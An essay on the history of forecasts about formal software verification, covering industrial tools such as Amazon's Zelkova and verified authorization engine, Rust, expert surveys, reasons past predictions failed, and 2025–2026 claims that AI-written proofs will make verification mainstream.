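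Suppose a driver acquires a lock at the start of a loop and records how many packets it has processed. If a new request is waiting, the driver releases the lock and adds 1 to the count. It repeats the loop only if the count has changed. The verifier checks this in three steps.

1. It replaces the driver with a much simpler program that records only whether the driver holds the lock.
2. It searches all the states of the simple program. Because this program ignores the count, it can repeat the loop without having released the lock, which would break the rule.
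3. It checks whether the real driver could behave that way. It could not, because the count changes only when the driver releases the lock. The tool therefore adds one more fact to the simple program, whether the count has changed, and searches again. This time it finds no violation.

The tool automatically found the invariant that makes the driver safe, so Hoare's hope that machines would find invariants came true for narrow properties. Driver writers did not have to write specifications either, because Microsoft wrote the rules once and they applied to every driver.

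Facebook's Infer checks mobile apps and other programs for errors such as memory leaks and the use of missing data. It grew out of separation logic, an extension of Hoare's rules to programs with pointers. Its developers first gave programmers long lists of possible errors, and the programmers fixed almost none of them. The developers then had the same tool comment on each change while the programmer was still working on it, and programmers fixed more than 70 percent of the errors it reported. Only the timing had changed, although Hoare and others had expected adoption to come from better provers. Infer can miss errors, so it does not provide the guarantee that McCarthy wanted.

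### How an access policy becomes a logical formula

Customers of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, write policies that determine who may use their data, and mistakes can expose private files to the whole internet. Amazon checks these policies with a tool called Zelkova, and Amazon Science's *Custom policy checks help democratize automated reasoning* explains how it works. In one example, a policy allows anyone to store files in a storage area called a bucket, and the customer wants to know whether people outside account 123456789012 can do so.

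1. Zelkova translates the policy into a formula that is true of exactly the requests it allows: the action is "store a file" and the resource is this bucket. The formula does not mention who makes the request, because the policy lets anyone do it.
2. It translates the customer's requirement into a second formula: the requester is account 123456789012.
3. It asks an SMT solver for a request that satisfies the first formula but not the second.
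4. The solver finds one, for example a request from account 111122223333. This counterexample shows the customer exactly what is wrong.

If the customer then adds a statement that denies every request from any other account, the first formula also requires the requester to be account 123456789012. The search is still for a requester who is not that account, and the solver can prove that no possible request meets both conditions. A simple text search would still flag the policy, because it contains the statement that allows access to anyone. The solver can also compare two versions of a policy by looking for a request that the new version allows and the old one does not.

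Most customers would never write the second formula, so Amazon added a service that lists who outside the customer's account has access to what. Customers still judge whether the specification is right, but they only have to decide whether each listed item is intentional.

Policies can contain wildcards, such as "photo-" followed by any text, which make the worst cases extremely hard to solve. De Millo and colleagues thought that results like this ruled out automatic verification. Amazon's Zelkova runs several solvers at once and takes the first answer, which usually arrives in anything from a fraction of a second to tens of seconds. If no solver finishes in time, Zelkova treats the bucket as public, which is safe but can lock out people who should have access. When Amazon's engineers tried to replace one solver with its newer version, some queries the old one had answered timed out, so they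 kept the old solver and added a new one.

The number of daily queries grew from about a thousand to a billion in five years. More recently, Amazon Science's *How academic collaboration delivers real-world security to Amazon customers* reported about one billion calls a day to a single solver, cvc5, across several services. Solvers therefore run constantly and unsupervised, but the query counts don't measure how many people benefit, because Amazon rechecks policies periodically and a single policy can generate many queries.

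### Models and proofs at Amazon

Amazon's engineers have used formal specification and model checking since 2011 (*How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods*, 2015). They began with TLA+, Lamport's language for describing systems mathematically. Many engineers found it hard to learn, so from 2019 Amazon developed P, a language for describing a system as a set of state machines that exchange messages. According to Brooker and Desai's *Systems Correctness Practices at AWS* (2025), the team behind the storage service S3 used P when it changed the service to guarantee that anyone reading a file sees the latest version. Model checking found several design errors before the change reached customers.

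A model of a design can be correct while the program that implements it is wrong. Amazon reduces this risk with a tool that compares records of the running system's behaviour with what the P model allows. Modelling has also saved money. Engineers checking a design for Amazon's Aurora database found that they could commit a transaction across several machines in one and a half network round trips instead of two.

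Amazon reserves full proof for a few critical components. One is the engine that decides whether to allow each request to its cloud services, about a billion a second. *Formally Verified Cloud-Scale Authorization* (Chakarov, Geldenhuys and colleagues) describes how Amazon spent four years replacing this engine with a formally verified one. Amazon wrote the new engine in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and translated it into Java.

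| Part of the new engine | Lines of Dafny |
|---|---|
| Specification and proofs | 11,570 |
| Assumptions about Java's libraries | 1,557 |
| Program | 2,751 |

Amazon's new engine had roughly five lines of specification, proof and assumptions for every line of program, compared with 23 lines of proof for each line of seL4. Specification, proof and programming took about a third of the effort, building the translator took another third, and testing took the rest. The new engine had to behave exactly like the old one, including in ways that nobody had written down. Throughout 2023 the team ran both engines on real requests and compared their decisions, which revealed cases where the specification was wrong. The eighth version agreed with the old engine on 10^15 requests, about twelve days of traffic at a billion a second. Amazon launched it in 2024 without incident, and it was three times as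 fast as the old engine.

This is probably the best industrial evidence that proof can be worth the effort on software that must keep changing, though it comes from Amazon's own staff. It also shows why proof seldom replaces testing. Amazon proved that the program matched the specification but needed tests to check that the specification matched the old engine. Amazon took a similar approach with its policy language, Cedar. According to *Cedar*, the team proved properties of a model and then ran millions of automated tests to compare the model with the Rust program that customers use.

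Brooker and Desai also count fuzzing, which runs a program on large numbers of generated inputs, among Amazon's "formal and semi-formal" methods. This is reasonable for engineers who want reliable services, but it means that "Amazon uses formal methods" can refer to anything from proof to sophisticated testing.

### Type checkers, Rust and browsers

The formal method that most programmers use is the type checker, which Hoare named in 1996 as one of theory's main contributions. Type checking developed partly through work on machine-checked proofs. Milner created the language ML for writing proof procedures in LCF. ML's type checker ensured that a program could produce a theorem only by applying the rules of the logic. It also worked out most types without the programmer declaring them, an ability that later languages adopted.

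Rust, whose first stable version appeared in 2015, extends type checking to memory use. Each piece of data has one owner, and the program frees the memory when the owner goes out of scope. Other parts of the program may borrow the data, but while one part can change it, no other part may use it.

Suppose a program keeps a reference to the first item in a list and then adds an item to the end. If the list has run out of room, the computer may copy it to a larger area and free the old one, leaving the reference pointing at memory that may now hold something else. A C++ compiler accepts this program, and an attacker may be able to exploit the error. The Rust compiler rejects it, because adding an item changes the list while the reference still borrows from it. The compiler has checked a small proof obligation without the programmer having to write a specification.

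The guarantee does not cover sections marked "unsafe", where programmers are responsible for memory themselves, and it does not ensure that the program does what its users want. Even so, Google reported in 2024 that memory errors had fallen from 76 percent to 24 percent of Android's security vulnerabilities in about five years, as programmers wrote more new code in Rust and other memory-safe languages. Some of those languages, such as Java, prevent memory errors mainly through checks while the program runs, so Rust's proofs account for only part of the decline.

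Browsers contain code with much stronger guarantees. From 2017 Firefox used verified routines from Project Everest's research, and Chrome soon adopted verified arithmetic for its secure connections. The Firefox proofs cover full functional correctness. They also show that the sequence of instructions does not depend on secret data, which rules out one kind of timing leak that seL4's proofs did not cover. Cryptographic code suits formal proof because the routines are short, their specifications are published standards, and a single arithmetic mistake can compromise millions of users. Proof also lets programmers make optimisations that would otherwise be too risky. Amazon used a proof assistant to verify changes that made RSA encryption up to 94 percent faster on one of its processors.

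The prediction by Hoare's generation that most new software would one day carry some machine-checked guarantee came true only if type checking counts. Garavel and colleagues count type checking and static analysis as "lightweight" formal methods and consider a definition limited to proof too restrictive, while Abrial would exclude both. Several of Garavel's respondents remarked that people tend to rename a formal tool once it succeeds. This renaming makes the field look less successful than it is.

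### What the surveys measure

In June 2020, Garavel and colleagues carried out the largest recent survey of experts, with 130 responses from 170 people invited. They started their list with 94 people who had organised or spoken at one conference series on industrial formal methods, then added others they knew of. Respondents included Hoare and two other Turing Award winners.

| Question | Answers |
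|---|---|
| How do you judge the impact on industrial software practice? | Success 3%, partial success 64%, partial failure 29%, failure 2% |
| Are formal methods ready for extensive use in industry? | Yes 27%, to a limited extent 68%, no 4% |
| Will they eventually spread more widely in industry? | Definitely 38%, probably 52%, probably not 7% |
| Who will use them? | Many mainstream engineers 42%, a few skilled experts 44% |
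| When will a major breakthrough come? | Within 5 years 12%, within 10 years 18%, within 25 years 7%, not really 34% |

The respondents had spent their careers on formal methods, so the survey measures opinion within the field rather than how many companies use the methods. They had good reason to rate their own field highly, which makes their low rating for its industrial impact more informative than their optimism about its future. The forecast that 90 percent of them made has no date, and the questionnaire defined formal methods so broadly that almost any new checking tool could make it come true.

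The experts were more cautious about how formal methods would be used. In their comments, many expected mainstream engineers to use automatic tools hidden inside ordinary development software, while specialists would still do the specification and interactive proof. Asked where formal methods would be most useful, 78 percent chose generating test cases and only 45 percent chose certifying the final code. Half a century earlier, Dijkstra had expected proof to make most testing unnecessary.

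Respondents most often blamed slow adoption on engineers' lack of training, which 72 percent chose, while 27 percent thought formal methods too costly for no immediate benefit. The iFACTS project casts some doubt on that ranking. Its developers ran three-day courses in reading Z for 75 people, including air traffic controllers, who became fluent after about a week on the job. The 11 who learned to write Z needed three months. A company that can train its staff in weeks and still chooses not to prove its programs has probably decided that the proofs are not worth the cost.

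Surveys of practitioners have similar limits. Gleirscher and Marmsoler's *Formal Methods in Dependable Systems Engineering* (2020) surveyed professionals in Europe and North America online and found a growing intention to use formal methods. But it asked about mission-critical software, people who like formal methods are more likely to answer such a survey, and those who intend to use them may not do so. A survey of barriers to formal methods in aerospace, cited by Garavel and colleagues, reached 31 people in nine organisations.

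The best data cover chip makers, because Siemens EDA has repeated its survey questions for years. Its *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) covers 604 people, more than half of them working on custom chips. Processor and AI chip projects were particularly well represented, which may raise the apparent level of adoption because large designs use formal tools more. None of these surveys sampled ordinary programmers at random, so they can't show what share of all software projects uses formal methods beyond type checking.

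### What the successes have in common

| Use | What the tool or proof establishes | Source of the specification | Who pays for a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel's arithmetic circuits | Correct results for every input | Published standard | Intel |
| Driverless metro | Safety functions behave as specified | Long-established railway rules | Operator and supplier |
| A340 flight control | No run-time errors | Rules of the C language | Airbus and its airlines |
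| Windows drivers | Correct use of the operating system | Microsoft, once for all drivers | Microsoft, through its reputation |
| Amazon's authorization engine | Same decisions as the old engine | Ten years of existing behaviour | Amazon and its customers |

Most of the widespread uses concern narrow properties that a tool can check automatically. The proofs for exceptions such as Intel's circuits and Amazon's engine cover much more, and they took specialists years. In those cases the specification was stable, so a proof remained useful for a long time, and the company had strong reasons to fear a failure. Proofs that take this much work seem to need both conditions, while a narrow property and a good tool seem to be enough when a proof takes almost no effort.

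The second condition explains some of the earlier failures, such as DEC's secure kernel, which had a stable security model but too few buyers. Intel at first tried to leave the cost of the Pentium bug with its customers. If they had accepted that, Intel would have had much less reason to invest in verification.

Payroll systems and user interfaces, the examples that De Millo, Lipton and Perlis gave in 1979, meet neither condition. Their requirements change constantly, and most of their failures are cheap to fix. Programmers now write them with type checkers and sometimes static analysers, but rarely prove them correct.

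## The reasoning errors behind the failed forecasts

Few forecasters since 1961 asked whether the software they had in mind had a stable specification, or who would pay when it failed. The forecasters included some of the best computer scientists of their time, so ignorance of the subject does not explain why so many were wrong. Their mistakes were mostly about costs, customers and competing methods, and critics made some of the same mistakes as advocates.

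### Possible in principle

In his proposal to NASA, McCarthy wrote that it should "in principle" be possible to prove that a program meets its specification instead of testing it on a limited number of cases. He was right, but a task can be possible in principle and still take far too much work, as testing every input of Dijkstra's multiplier would. Advocates of proof in the 1960s and 1970s rarely estimated how long it would take to prove a program of realistic size correct.

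Some critics made the same mistake in reverse. De Millo and colleagues used a worst-case result about formulas to argue against automatic verifiers, and Fetzer argued that absolute guarantees were impossible. Both points are correct, but neither can be used to estimate how often a prover will fail on ordinary programs or how often verified programs will crash. Hoare avoided the error in 1969 by saying that proof would stay difficult until much better techniques arrived. McCarthy's forecast about proof checkers, which was right, also avoided it.

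A related mistake was generalising from small programs, although McCarthy's own proposal contained evidence against doing so. He and a colleague had proved a translator for arithmetic expressions correct, and the colleague had extended the method to simple programs. McCarthy admitted that the complicated formalism had discouraged attempts on larger languages. He also reported that an IBM group in Vienna, which had used some of his ideas to define the large language PL/I, had run into severe complications.

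Size matters because the parts of a program can interfere with each other. If every pair of parts can interact, a program with 10 parts has 45 interactions to reason about, and one with 100 parts has 4,950. Dijkstra expected effort to grow only in proportion to program length, which requires good abstraction to remove nearly all of these interactions. The seL4 team managed this for many changes to its kernel, but not for all of them.

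Hoare did not make this mistake either, since he expected proof to work at first only for quite simple designs. De Millo and colleagues recognised it in others. They were right that nobody in 1979 had shown that small proofs would add up to large ones, but they went too far in concluding that nobody ever would.

### Who pays for errors

Dijkstra thought in 1972 that the need for better software was already strong enough for his revolution. But people can need something that nobody is willing to pay for. In *Programming methodologies, their objectives and their nature*, Dijkstra recalled a disastrous talk about proof at a large software house. The managers told him that correctness was their last goal, and that it was more important to sell a product so buggy and badly documented that the customer would need them for the maintenance contract too.

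This anecdote is about one cynical company, but honest developers face a milder version of the same incentive. Users bear most of the cost of errors, and Hoare noted in 2009 that they bear it in small, frequent amounts, so no single user loses enough to justify paying for a proof.

McCarthy overlooked this when he looked forward to customers refusing to buy unproved programs. The mistake fits the planners of the Orange Book less neatly, because the government was both the victim of insecure computers and the intended customer, though the officials who worried about secrecy were not the ones choosing what to buy. It also doesn't fully fit the 2007 manifesto of the Verified Software Initiative. Hoare and colleagues put the cost of software errors at around a hundred billion dollars a year and acknowledged that producers and users share it. They believed that verification could recover much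 of this money but did not say how much would go to the companies doing the verifying.

Who bears the costs also explains why accidents had different effects. The Therac-25 and Ariane 5 accidents did not persuade managers to adopt proof, but Intel's division bug did, because Intel paid for the faulty chips and could not test every pair of numbers. An accident can therefore trigger adoption when the manufacturer pays for it and cheaper remedies will not prevent the next one, whereas the forecasters had expected public alarm to be enough.

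Mandates were a poor trigger for a different reason. *Understanding and Improving Technology Transfer in Software Engineering* (Pfleeger, 1998) reviewed how new techniques spread, drawing on the sociologist Everett Rogers, who divided potential adopters of an innovation into five groups.

| Group | Share of potential users | Risk they face | What usually persuades them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Innovators | 2.5% | Very high | Personal contact with the developers |
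| Early adopters | 13.5% | High | Published reports of success |
| Early majority | 34% | Moderate | A well-packaged product |
| Late majority | 34% | Low | Their usual supplier |
| Laggards | 16% | Very low | A rule |

Rules requiring a technique work best late in its adoption, when it has proved itself and only reluctant users remain. The Orange Book and the British defence standard imposed such rules early. Pfleeger criticised the British ministry for insisting on formal methods when there was little evidence of their benefits, and compared this with the American military's insistence on Ada.

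She also gave examples of companies adopting new ideas without waiting for evidence. Programmers wrote in Java while its standard was still changing, and many companies adopted a model of good software management before anyone had measured its effects. So conservatism alone cannot explain why industry was so slow to take up proof.

### Competing methods

People who predicted collapse assumed that programs would grow while every method except proof stayed the same. Hoare admitted making this mistake about testing. Dijkstra made a similar mistake when he credited a new style of programming with savings that other changes might also produce.

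The blog Wordyard (2006) judged that the part of Dijkstra's forecast about cost "essentially came true". This is defensible, because Dijkstra was talking about the kind of system that strained programmers in 1972, and a few decades later a small team could build many such systems cheaply. But this became possible well after his deadline, and most of the saving would come from faster computers, better languages and other people's code.

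Later forecasters were more careful. In 2007, Hoare and colleagues presented verification as an addition to testing and other techniques, not a replacement for them. Competing methods can also be expensive. Hoare reported in 1996 that comprehensive testing of critical space software was said to multiply costs by four. Proof competes much better with testing that expensive, and aircraft manufacturers replaced some of their required tests with it.

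### An illustration of when proof pays

Cook argues that the right degree of formality depends on the probability and consequences of errors and on the cost of reducing them. The following inequality also considers who bears the consequences. It is only an illustration, and nobody has tested it.

```
specification + proof + upkeep  <  expected loss avoided × developer's share
```

Suppose a company wants to prove a 10,000-line component correct. At half a person-day per line, roughly what seL4 took, the proof would take 5,000 person-days, or about 23 person-years. If writing the specification takes another 1,000 days, and repairing the specification and proof as the program changes takes 500 days a year for ten years, the total is 11,000 person-days, or $11 million at $1,000 a day.

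| Share of the loss that falls on the developer | Loss the proof must avoid over ten years |
|---|---|
| 100% | $11 million |
| 40% | $27.5 million |
| 10% | $110 million |

A forecaster who counted only the cost of the proof and assumed that the developer would gain everything users saved would put the threshold at $5 million. Including the other costs and giving the developer a 40 percent share makes the threshold more than five times as high. Forty percent is a reasonable guess for ordinary software because users bear more than half the cost of errors.

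The "loss avoided" also depends on what the company would do without proof. Suppose errors would cost $100 million without any precautions, and proof would prevent 95 percent of this. The developer's 40 percent share of the saving is $38 million, far more than proof costs. But if reviews, tests and quick restarts have already cut the expected loss to $20 million, proof can save only $19 million more. The developer's share is then $7.6 million, which is $3.4 million less than proof costs. Proof would still pay if it replaced more than $3.4 million of testing, as it might for a company that stopped unit testing its proved software, like the developers of the Paris metro line.

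McCarthy and Dijkstra both left out some of the work. McCarthy expected specifications to be much shorter than programs, which is often true, but a short specification can take a long time to get right. Dijkstra's forecast covered the effort of designing and implementing a system, but organisations were spending about half their staff hours on existing programs. One commenter on Cook's post wrote that, in his experience, maintaining a formal proof takes much more work than maintaining the code.

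The Verified Software Initiative aimed for programs that could keep changing while remaining verified, and its proposal listed the difficulty of writing specifications as a weakness. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis had made specifications and constant change central to their case against program verification. They were wrong to treat these problems as prohibitive for every program, since both are modest for a compression algorithm or an arithmetic circuit.

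### Many conditions at once

A forecaster can find that each condition for success is likely and wrongly conclude that success is likely. If a plan depends on five independent conditions, each with a probability of 0.7, the probability that all five hold is 0.7⁵, or about 0.17.

The Verified Software Initiative depended on about five such conditions, including continuous funding and enough trained researchers. Its founders listed them and admitted that the project might fail, so they avoided this error. A better example is *GC6*, a web page about the British part of the same challenge. It predicted that formal methods could become widespread and transform industrial practice, "given the right computer-based tools". That phrase covers several conditions, since the tools would have to be powerful enough, work with the languages companies already used, and be easy enough for ordinary programmers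 to learn.

Multiplying the probabilities of Dijkstra's conditions would not have improved his forecast much, because there were only three and the failure of one, technical feasibility, was enough to make the forecast wrong.

The calculation also overstates the risk when conditions depend on each other. Funding pays for both researchers and tools, so a project that gets it is more likely to get everything else. If the five conditions always held or failed together, the probability of success would be 0.7. Some goals also need only some of the conditions. The initiative's million lines of verified code probably exist, even though nobody funded the long international programme that was supposed to produce them.

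### What the sceptics took for granted

De Millo and colleagues claimed in the abstract of their 1979 paper that formal verifications, "no matter how obtained", will not play the role in computing that proofs play in mathematics. This claim covers every tool anyone might ever build, but their evidence came from the provers of the 1970s. Their argument would have been stronger if they had considered what would change if computers became a thousand times faster, which was reasonable to expect even then.

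Robert Glass, an American writer on software engineering, made a similar mistake in *The Research Crisis* (1994), which pretends to look back from 2020 on the foolishness of twentieth-century computing research. The narrator recalls that advocates of formal verification had pushed "that particular wheelbarrow uphill" for over 30 years, and presents this as an example of the kind of idea that researchers have since learned to discard. In fact, Intel, Airbus and Amazon were all using formal verification in 2020.

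Glass also quoted Norman Fenton, who had written that there was no hard evidence that formal methods were cost-effective on a realistic safety-critical system, that they delivered reliability more cheaply than older methods with enhanced testing, or that enough people could learn to use them. Fenton was largely right about the evidence of his day, but Glass used the lack of evidence to make a forecast.

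Brooks avoided assuming that automation would stand still by limiting his prediction to ten years, and Fetzer's argument does not depend on automation. Hoare, an optimist, made the mistake of underestimating automation in another field when he classed professional Go as too difficult for a grand challenge. The sceptics would have done very well if they had set a date, since "not before 2000" would have been an excellent forecast in 1979, whereas "out of the question" was bound to become wrong if provers kept improving.

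The critics also assumed that people can trust a proof only if other people read it, and even Dijkstra, who fiercely opposed them, partly shared this assumption. Thirty years later, Asperti, Geuvers and Natarajan (2009), in *Social processes, program verification and all that*, accepted that proof and programming are both social activities, but thought that formal verification was compatible with this and should make collaboration easier.

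Lipton reports that a colleague of Harry Lewis accused the 1977 version of "polemical overreach". The criticism is fair as applied to the claim about reading proofs, but less fair as applied to the point about specifications.

### How long software technologies take

Forecasters could have avoided some of these errors by asking how long similar changes had taken. In 1985 Samuel Redwine and William Riddle published a study of how software technologies move from an idea to widespread use, based on case histories. They divided the process into six phases, from basic research to "popularization", which they measured at 40 and 70 percent of the technical community. According to Pfleeger, they found that technologies took an average of 17 years to get from a formulated concept to the point where popularization could begin. The fastest took 11 years and the slowest 23.

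*Software Technology Maturation and Software Security* (Locklear, 2019) lists the phase that each of 14 technologies, including formal verification, had reached by 1985.

| Phase | Technologies |
|---|---|
| Popularization | Software engineering principles, compiler construction, structured programming, Unix, Smalltalk-80, an Air Force regulation on software |
| Use outside the group that developed it | Formal verification, abstract data types, cost models, two development methods |
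| Use inside the group that developed it | Knowledge-based systems |
| Development | Software metrics, a Defense Department standard |

By 1985, verification had been in development for 18 years counting from Floyd's 1967 paper, or 24 years counting from McCarthy's first proposal. If it had matched the slowest of the other technologies, it would have been ready for general use by 1990. It was not, so even this base rate was too optimistic.

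The base rate is probably biased too, because a technology that has not reached the last phase has no completion time to average. If Redwine and Riddle averaged only the technologies that had reached it, they left out the slow ones and the failures. Pfleeger also complained that they had counted processes, standards and products together as "technology". According to Locklear, Redwine and Riddle themselves warned that they had too few cases to establish a normal time, and that it would be difficult or impossible to predict one technology's progress from that of the others.

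Other estimates are similar. In 1996 Hoare described a gap of about twenty years between research and practice, and the 1994 magazine article *Software's Chronic Crisis* gave 18 years as typical. The article may have relied on the same study, so its figure may not be independent confirmation.

These figures are still useful for judging deadlines. In 1972 Dijkstra allowed less than eight years, whereas the fastest technology in Redwine and Riddle's study took 11. The part of his programme that needed no proofs did spread before his deadline, since Redwine and Riddle dated the popularization of structured programming to 1976. The Verified Software Initiative's 15 years look reasonable for a new technology, but verification was already 40 years old in 2007, more than twice the average time.

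In 1979 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky distinguished the inside view, in which people forecast from the details of their own plan, from the outside view, which starts from the results of similar ventures. The method they outlined became known as reference-class forecasting. A forecaster chooses a set of similar finished projects and adjusts the new estimate to match their results. *Reference class forecasting* (Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, 2025) cites an average cost overrun of 73 percent for information technology projects. A planner who expects a new system to cost $10 million should therefore start from about $17 million.

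*From Nobel Prize to project management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) noted that the American Planning Association had endorsed reference class forecasting in 2005, and the British government later required it for transport projects. Cantarelli and colleagues reviewed 61 articles about the method. One of these, using data on 420 building projects in Turkey, found that it improved forecasts. The same researchers found elsewhere that it was most accurate early in a project, and that other methods did better once the design was complete. A study in Iceland found no clear reason to switch because the existing forecasts were good. Some critics think that overruns come mostly from complexity and honest error, not from bias. Cantarelli and colleagues consider the question far from settled.

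Planners often resist the outside view by insisting that their own case is different. *Uniqueness Bias* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier et al., 2024) defines this bias as the tendency of planners and managers to see their decisions as singular, and examines how it relates to forecast accuracy. Dijkstra's lecture contains a clear example. He acknowledged that anyone who extrapolated from the recent past would think his revolution had a negligible chance, and answered that "sometimes revolutions do take place", but did not estimate how often. Earlier in the lecture, he had said that groups able to look ahead successfully for ten years were "quite rare".

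The weakness of the outside view is that its forecast depends on the choice of reference class. If the class is software technologies in general, verification should have spread by 1990. If it is only methods that require programmers to write mathematical specifications, there are hardly any successes to extrapolate from. If it is automatic checkers, such as compilers' type checks, they suggest a much faster timetable, and narrow formal tools did spread in this way. Pfleeger adds that a technology may suit only some developers, so adoption should be measured as the share of those developers who use it. By that measure, proof has done well among designers of arithmetic circuits.

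The closest reference class is earlier forecasts about formal methods. McCarthy promised NASA that a three-year project would lead to practical application, Dijkstra promised nearly bug-free systems before 1980, a British minister expected VIPER to be used in critical equipment from the early 1990s, and Hoare and colleagues hoped for a common set of industrial tools by the early 2020s. None of these happened on time. The dated forecasts that succeeded were pessimistic, such as Hoare's private expectation in 1968 that industry would not use his research widely before he retired, and Brooks's forecast. This is a small sample of famous predictions, and predictions may become famous because they are bold. A past record also can't be used to predict a real break from the past, such as the one in computer Go.

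Expertise may not make forecasts much more accurate. DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025), in *Forecasting Social Science*, studied predictions of the results of 100 social science projects. Forecasters overestimated effects on average, experts in the relevant field were no more accurate than others, and the most confident forecasters were less accurate. Predicting the result of an experiment is very different from predicting an industry decades ahead, so this is only suggestive. But Hoare's hedged 1969 forecast has held up much better than confident forecasts such as "bound to fail" and "virtually free of bugs".

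### Whether false predictions do any good

Forecasters also have reasons to exaggerate. Cantarelli and colleagues distinguish optimism bias, which is sincere, from strategic misrepresentation, in which people distort the facts to win support for a project. McCarthy gave his five reasons for expecting proof to replace debugging in a request for money. Glass complained that computing researchers commonly began their papers by invoking a "software crisis" to gain attention for their ideas. Their main evidence was a government study that seemed to show that most software projects failed, because it had examined only projects that were already in trouble. Glass cited other data in which typical projects were about a third over budget and 22 percent behind schedule.

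Some evidence suggests that McCarthy's forecasts were not strategic misrepresentation. His request to NASA promised slightly less than his 1962 scientific paper had, and somebody exaggerating to get money would probably have done the reverse. The company marketing VIPER had a much clearer motive to exaggerate when it advertised the chip as formally proved. The sceptics also had an incentive to overstate their case, since a paper that declares a whole field doomed attracts more readers than one that predicts slow progress.

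Hoare defended false predictions in 1996. He wrote that the history of science and engineering is full of them, that they seem to be an "essential spur" to knowledge, and that researchers now needed them just to keep their shrinking funds. His example was President Nixon's campaign to cure cancer within ten years, which he said failed completely but contributed to the understanding on which molecular medicine depends. He concluded that nobody should blame researchers when the predictions that won their original funding fail, as long as their work has provided the basic understanding that later developments may need. He added that businessmen and politicians make far more expensive mistakes.

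The history of formal methods gives this defence some support. NASA's grant to McCarthy helped fund the work on LCF, which eventually led to the proof assistant used to verify seL4.

But for Hoare's argument to hold, he would also have to show that an honest forecast would have raised less money, or that the money would have done less good elsewhere. The US National Science Foundation paid for the preparation of the cautious 2007 manifesto, though nobody funded the full programme.

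The defence also leaves out those who acted on the predictions, such as Teknis, which chose VIPER for a railway project, and DEC, which spent years on its secure kernel. A research agency knows it is taking a risk and can spread its money over many projects, but a company that buys a chip because someone said its design was proved usually hasn't weighed that risk.

Exaggeration can also make engineers less willing to listen. Glass thought that practitioners resented constantly hearing that their work was late, expensive and unreliable, and that this made them suspicious of new theory. By 2009 Hoare had come to a similar view, writing that researchers who advocate their own results too directly provoke resistance. In the 1996 paper, he cited the epidemiologist Richard Doll's warning that scientists who urge industry to adopt their unfinished research harm their clients and lose their own objectivity.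 Doll's warning and Hoare's defence are compatible only if researchers save their bold predictions for research funders and give buyers a sober account of what the methods can do.

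## 2025–2026: the forecast that AI will make verification mainstream

On 8 December 2025, Martin Kleppmann, a distributed systems researcher, predicted that AI would make formal verification mainstream. Unlike McCarthy and Dijkstra, he began with the cost of proof. For most systems, he wrote, the expected cost of bugs is lower than the cost of the proofs that would eliminate them, partly because users bear the cost of the bugs. He gave seL4 as an example and guessed that only a few hundred people in the world could write such proofs, but he expected AI to change this.

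### Three premises and no deadline

Kleppmann's forecast has three premises.

1. Proof is about to become vastly cheaper, because large language models, the AI systems that generate text and code, are getting good at writing proofs.
2. AI-written code needs proof. Otherwise people would have to review it, and he would rather have the AI prove that its code is correct.
3. A proof checker makes up for the unreliability of language models, because it rejects an invalid proof and the model then has to try again.

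Kleppmann thought that proof writing might become fully automatic "in the next few years" and that verification would go mainstream "in the foreseeable future". He gave no year and did not define "mainstream", but he described a result in which programmers write a specification, an AI produces the program and its proof, and nobody reads the code, just as nobody reads compiled machine code. This is close to the most demanding meaning of "transform". He expected specifications to remain difficult and thought habit would soon hold back adoption more than technology.

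Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean and works at Amazon Web Services, made a broader forecast in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (de Moura, 2026). He predicted that engineers would rebuild the most critical software layer by layer with proofs built in, and listed cryptography, basic libraries, databases, parsers and compilers. "The question is not whether this happens, but when," he wrote in February. He was still describing this verified stack in an October interview, *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?* (Lorica, 2026). De Moura has an obvious interest in a forecast that favours Lean, though he wrote that the mission would have succeeded even if something better replaced Lean.

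On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down, along with a version checked in Lean. In response, the consultant John D. Cook called the fall in the cost of formal proof "revolutionary" in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026). He expected the same methods to work on security policies, financial contracts written as programs, and critical algorithms, all of which he considered easier than research mathematics.

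None of the three gave a date or a probability. De Moura repeated a prediction by Microsoft's chief technology officer that AI would generate 95 percent of all code by 2030, but that prediction doesn't cover proof. The experts who answered Garavel's 2020 survey did choose time spans for a major breakthrough. If AI provers are that breakthrough, the 12 percent who expected one within five years were about a year too early, and the 18 percent who expected one within ten were right.

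Keles thinks Kleppmann's forecast has already come true. In November 2026 Keles wrote that AI "has made formal verification go mainstream", citing a surge in startups, several large verification projects and the interest of prominent developers at AI companies. This is good evidence of enthusiasm but weak evidence that many programmers use proof. According to de Moura, over 200,000 people had installed Lean's programming environment by February. Even if the world has only 20 million programmers, that number equals only 1% of them, and many of Lean's users are mathematicians. Lean is only one of several such tools, and its use has surely grown since, but far more programmers would have to use such tools before proof became ordinary practice.

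### How an AI prover works

An AI prover repeats three steps: a language model proposes a proof, a solver or proof assistant checks it, and the model uses the error messages to repair it. The process might go as follows for Hoare's division program, whose postcondition is x = q·y + r and r < y.

1. The model proposes the invariant q·y + r ≤ x.
2. A verifier computes the verification conditions and passes them to a solver. The formula is true at the start, where it reads x ≤ x, and every pass through the loop preserves it. But it does not imply the postcondition, and the solver finds a counterexample with x = 17, y = 5, q = 0 and r = 2.
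3. The model receives the error message and changes ≤ to =. Now every condition holds.

Finding invariants took most of the effort in the first of seL4's two proofs. A model can help with this even if most of its attempts fail, because the proof checker identifies a successful one without human help. Ordinary code generation lacks this advantage, since a wrong program can look just like a right one. If each attempt had an independent 10 percent chance of success, the probability that at least one of 30 would succeed is about 96 percent. In practice the attempts are not independent, and a model that is missing a key idea may fail every time.

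Some provers combine a language model with older tools. *IsabeLLM* (2026) used a model to write a whole proof in Isabelle, then ran Sledgehammer, Isabelle's own automatic proof finder, on any line that failed. If errors remained, the model received the current state of the proof and tried again. The model supplied the plan, and Sledgehammer proved many of the routine steps. The paper applied the method to consensus, the problem of getting several computers to agree.

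Other provers build a proof one step at a time. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) describes one that keeps a collection of partial proofs. The model suggests next steps, simple rules correct mistakes in them, and Isabelle runs them. The prover then discards duplicates and any partial proof whose remaining goal has a counterexample and so can't be proved. It next extends the partial proof with the highest probability, calculated by multiplying the probabilities the model assigned to its steps.

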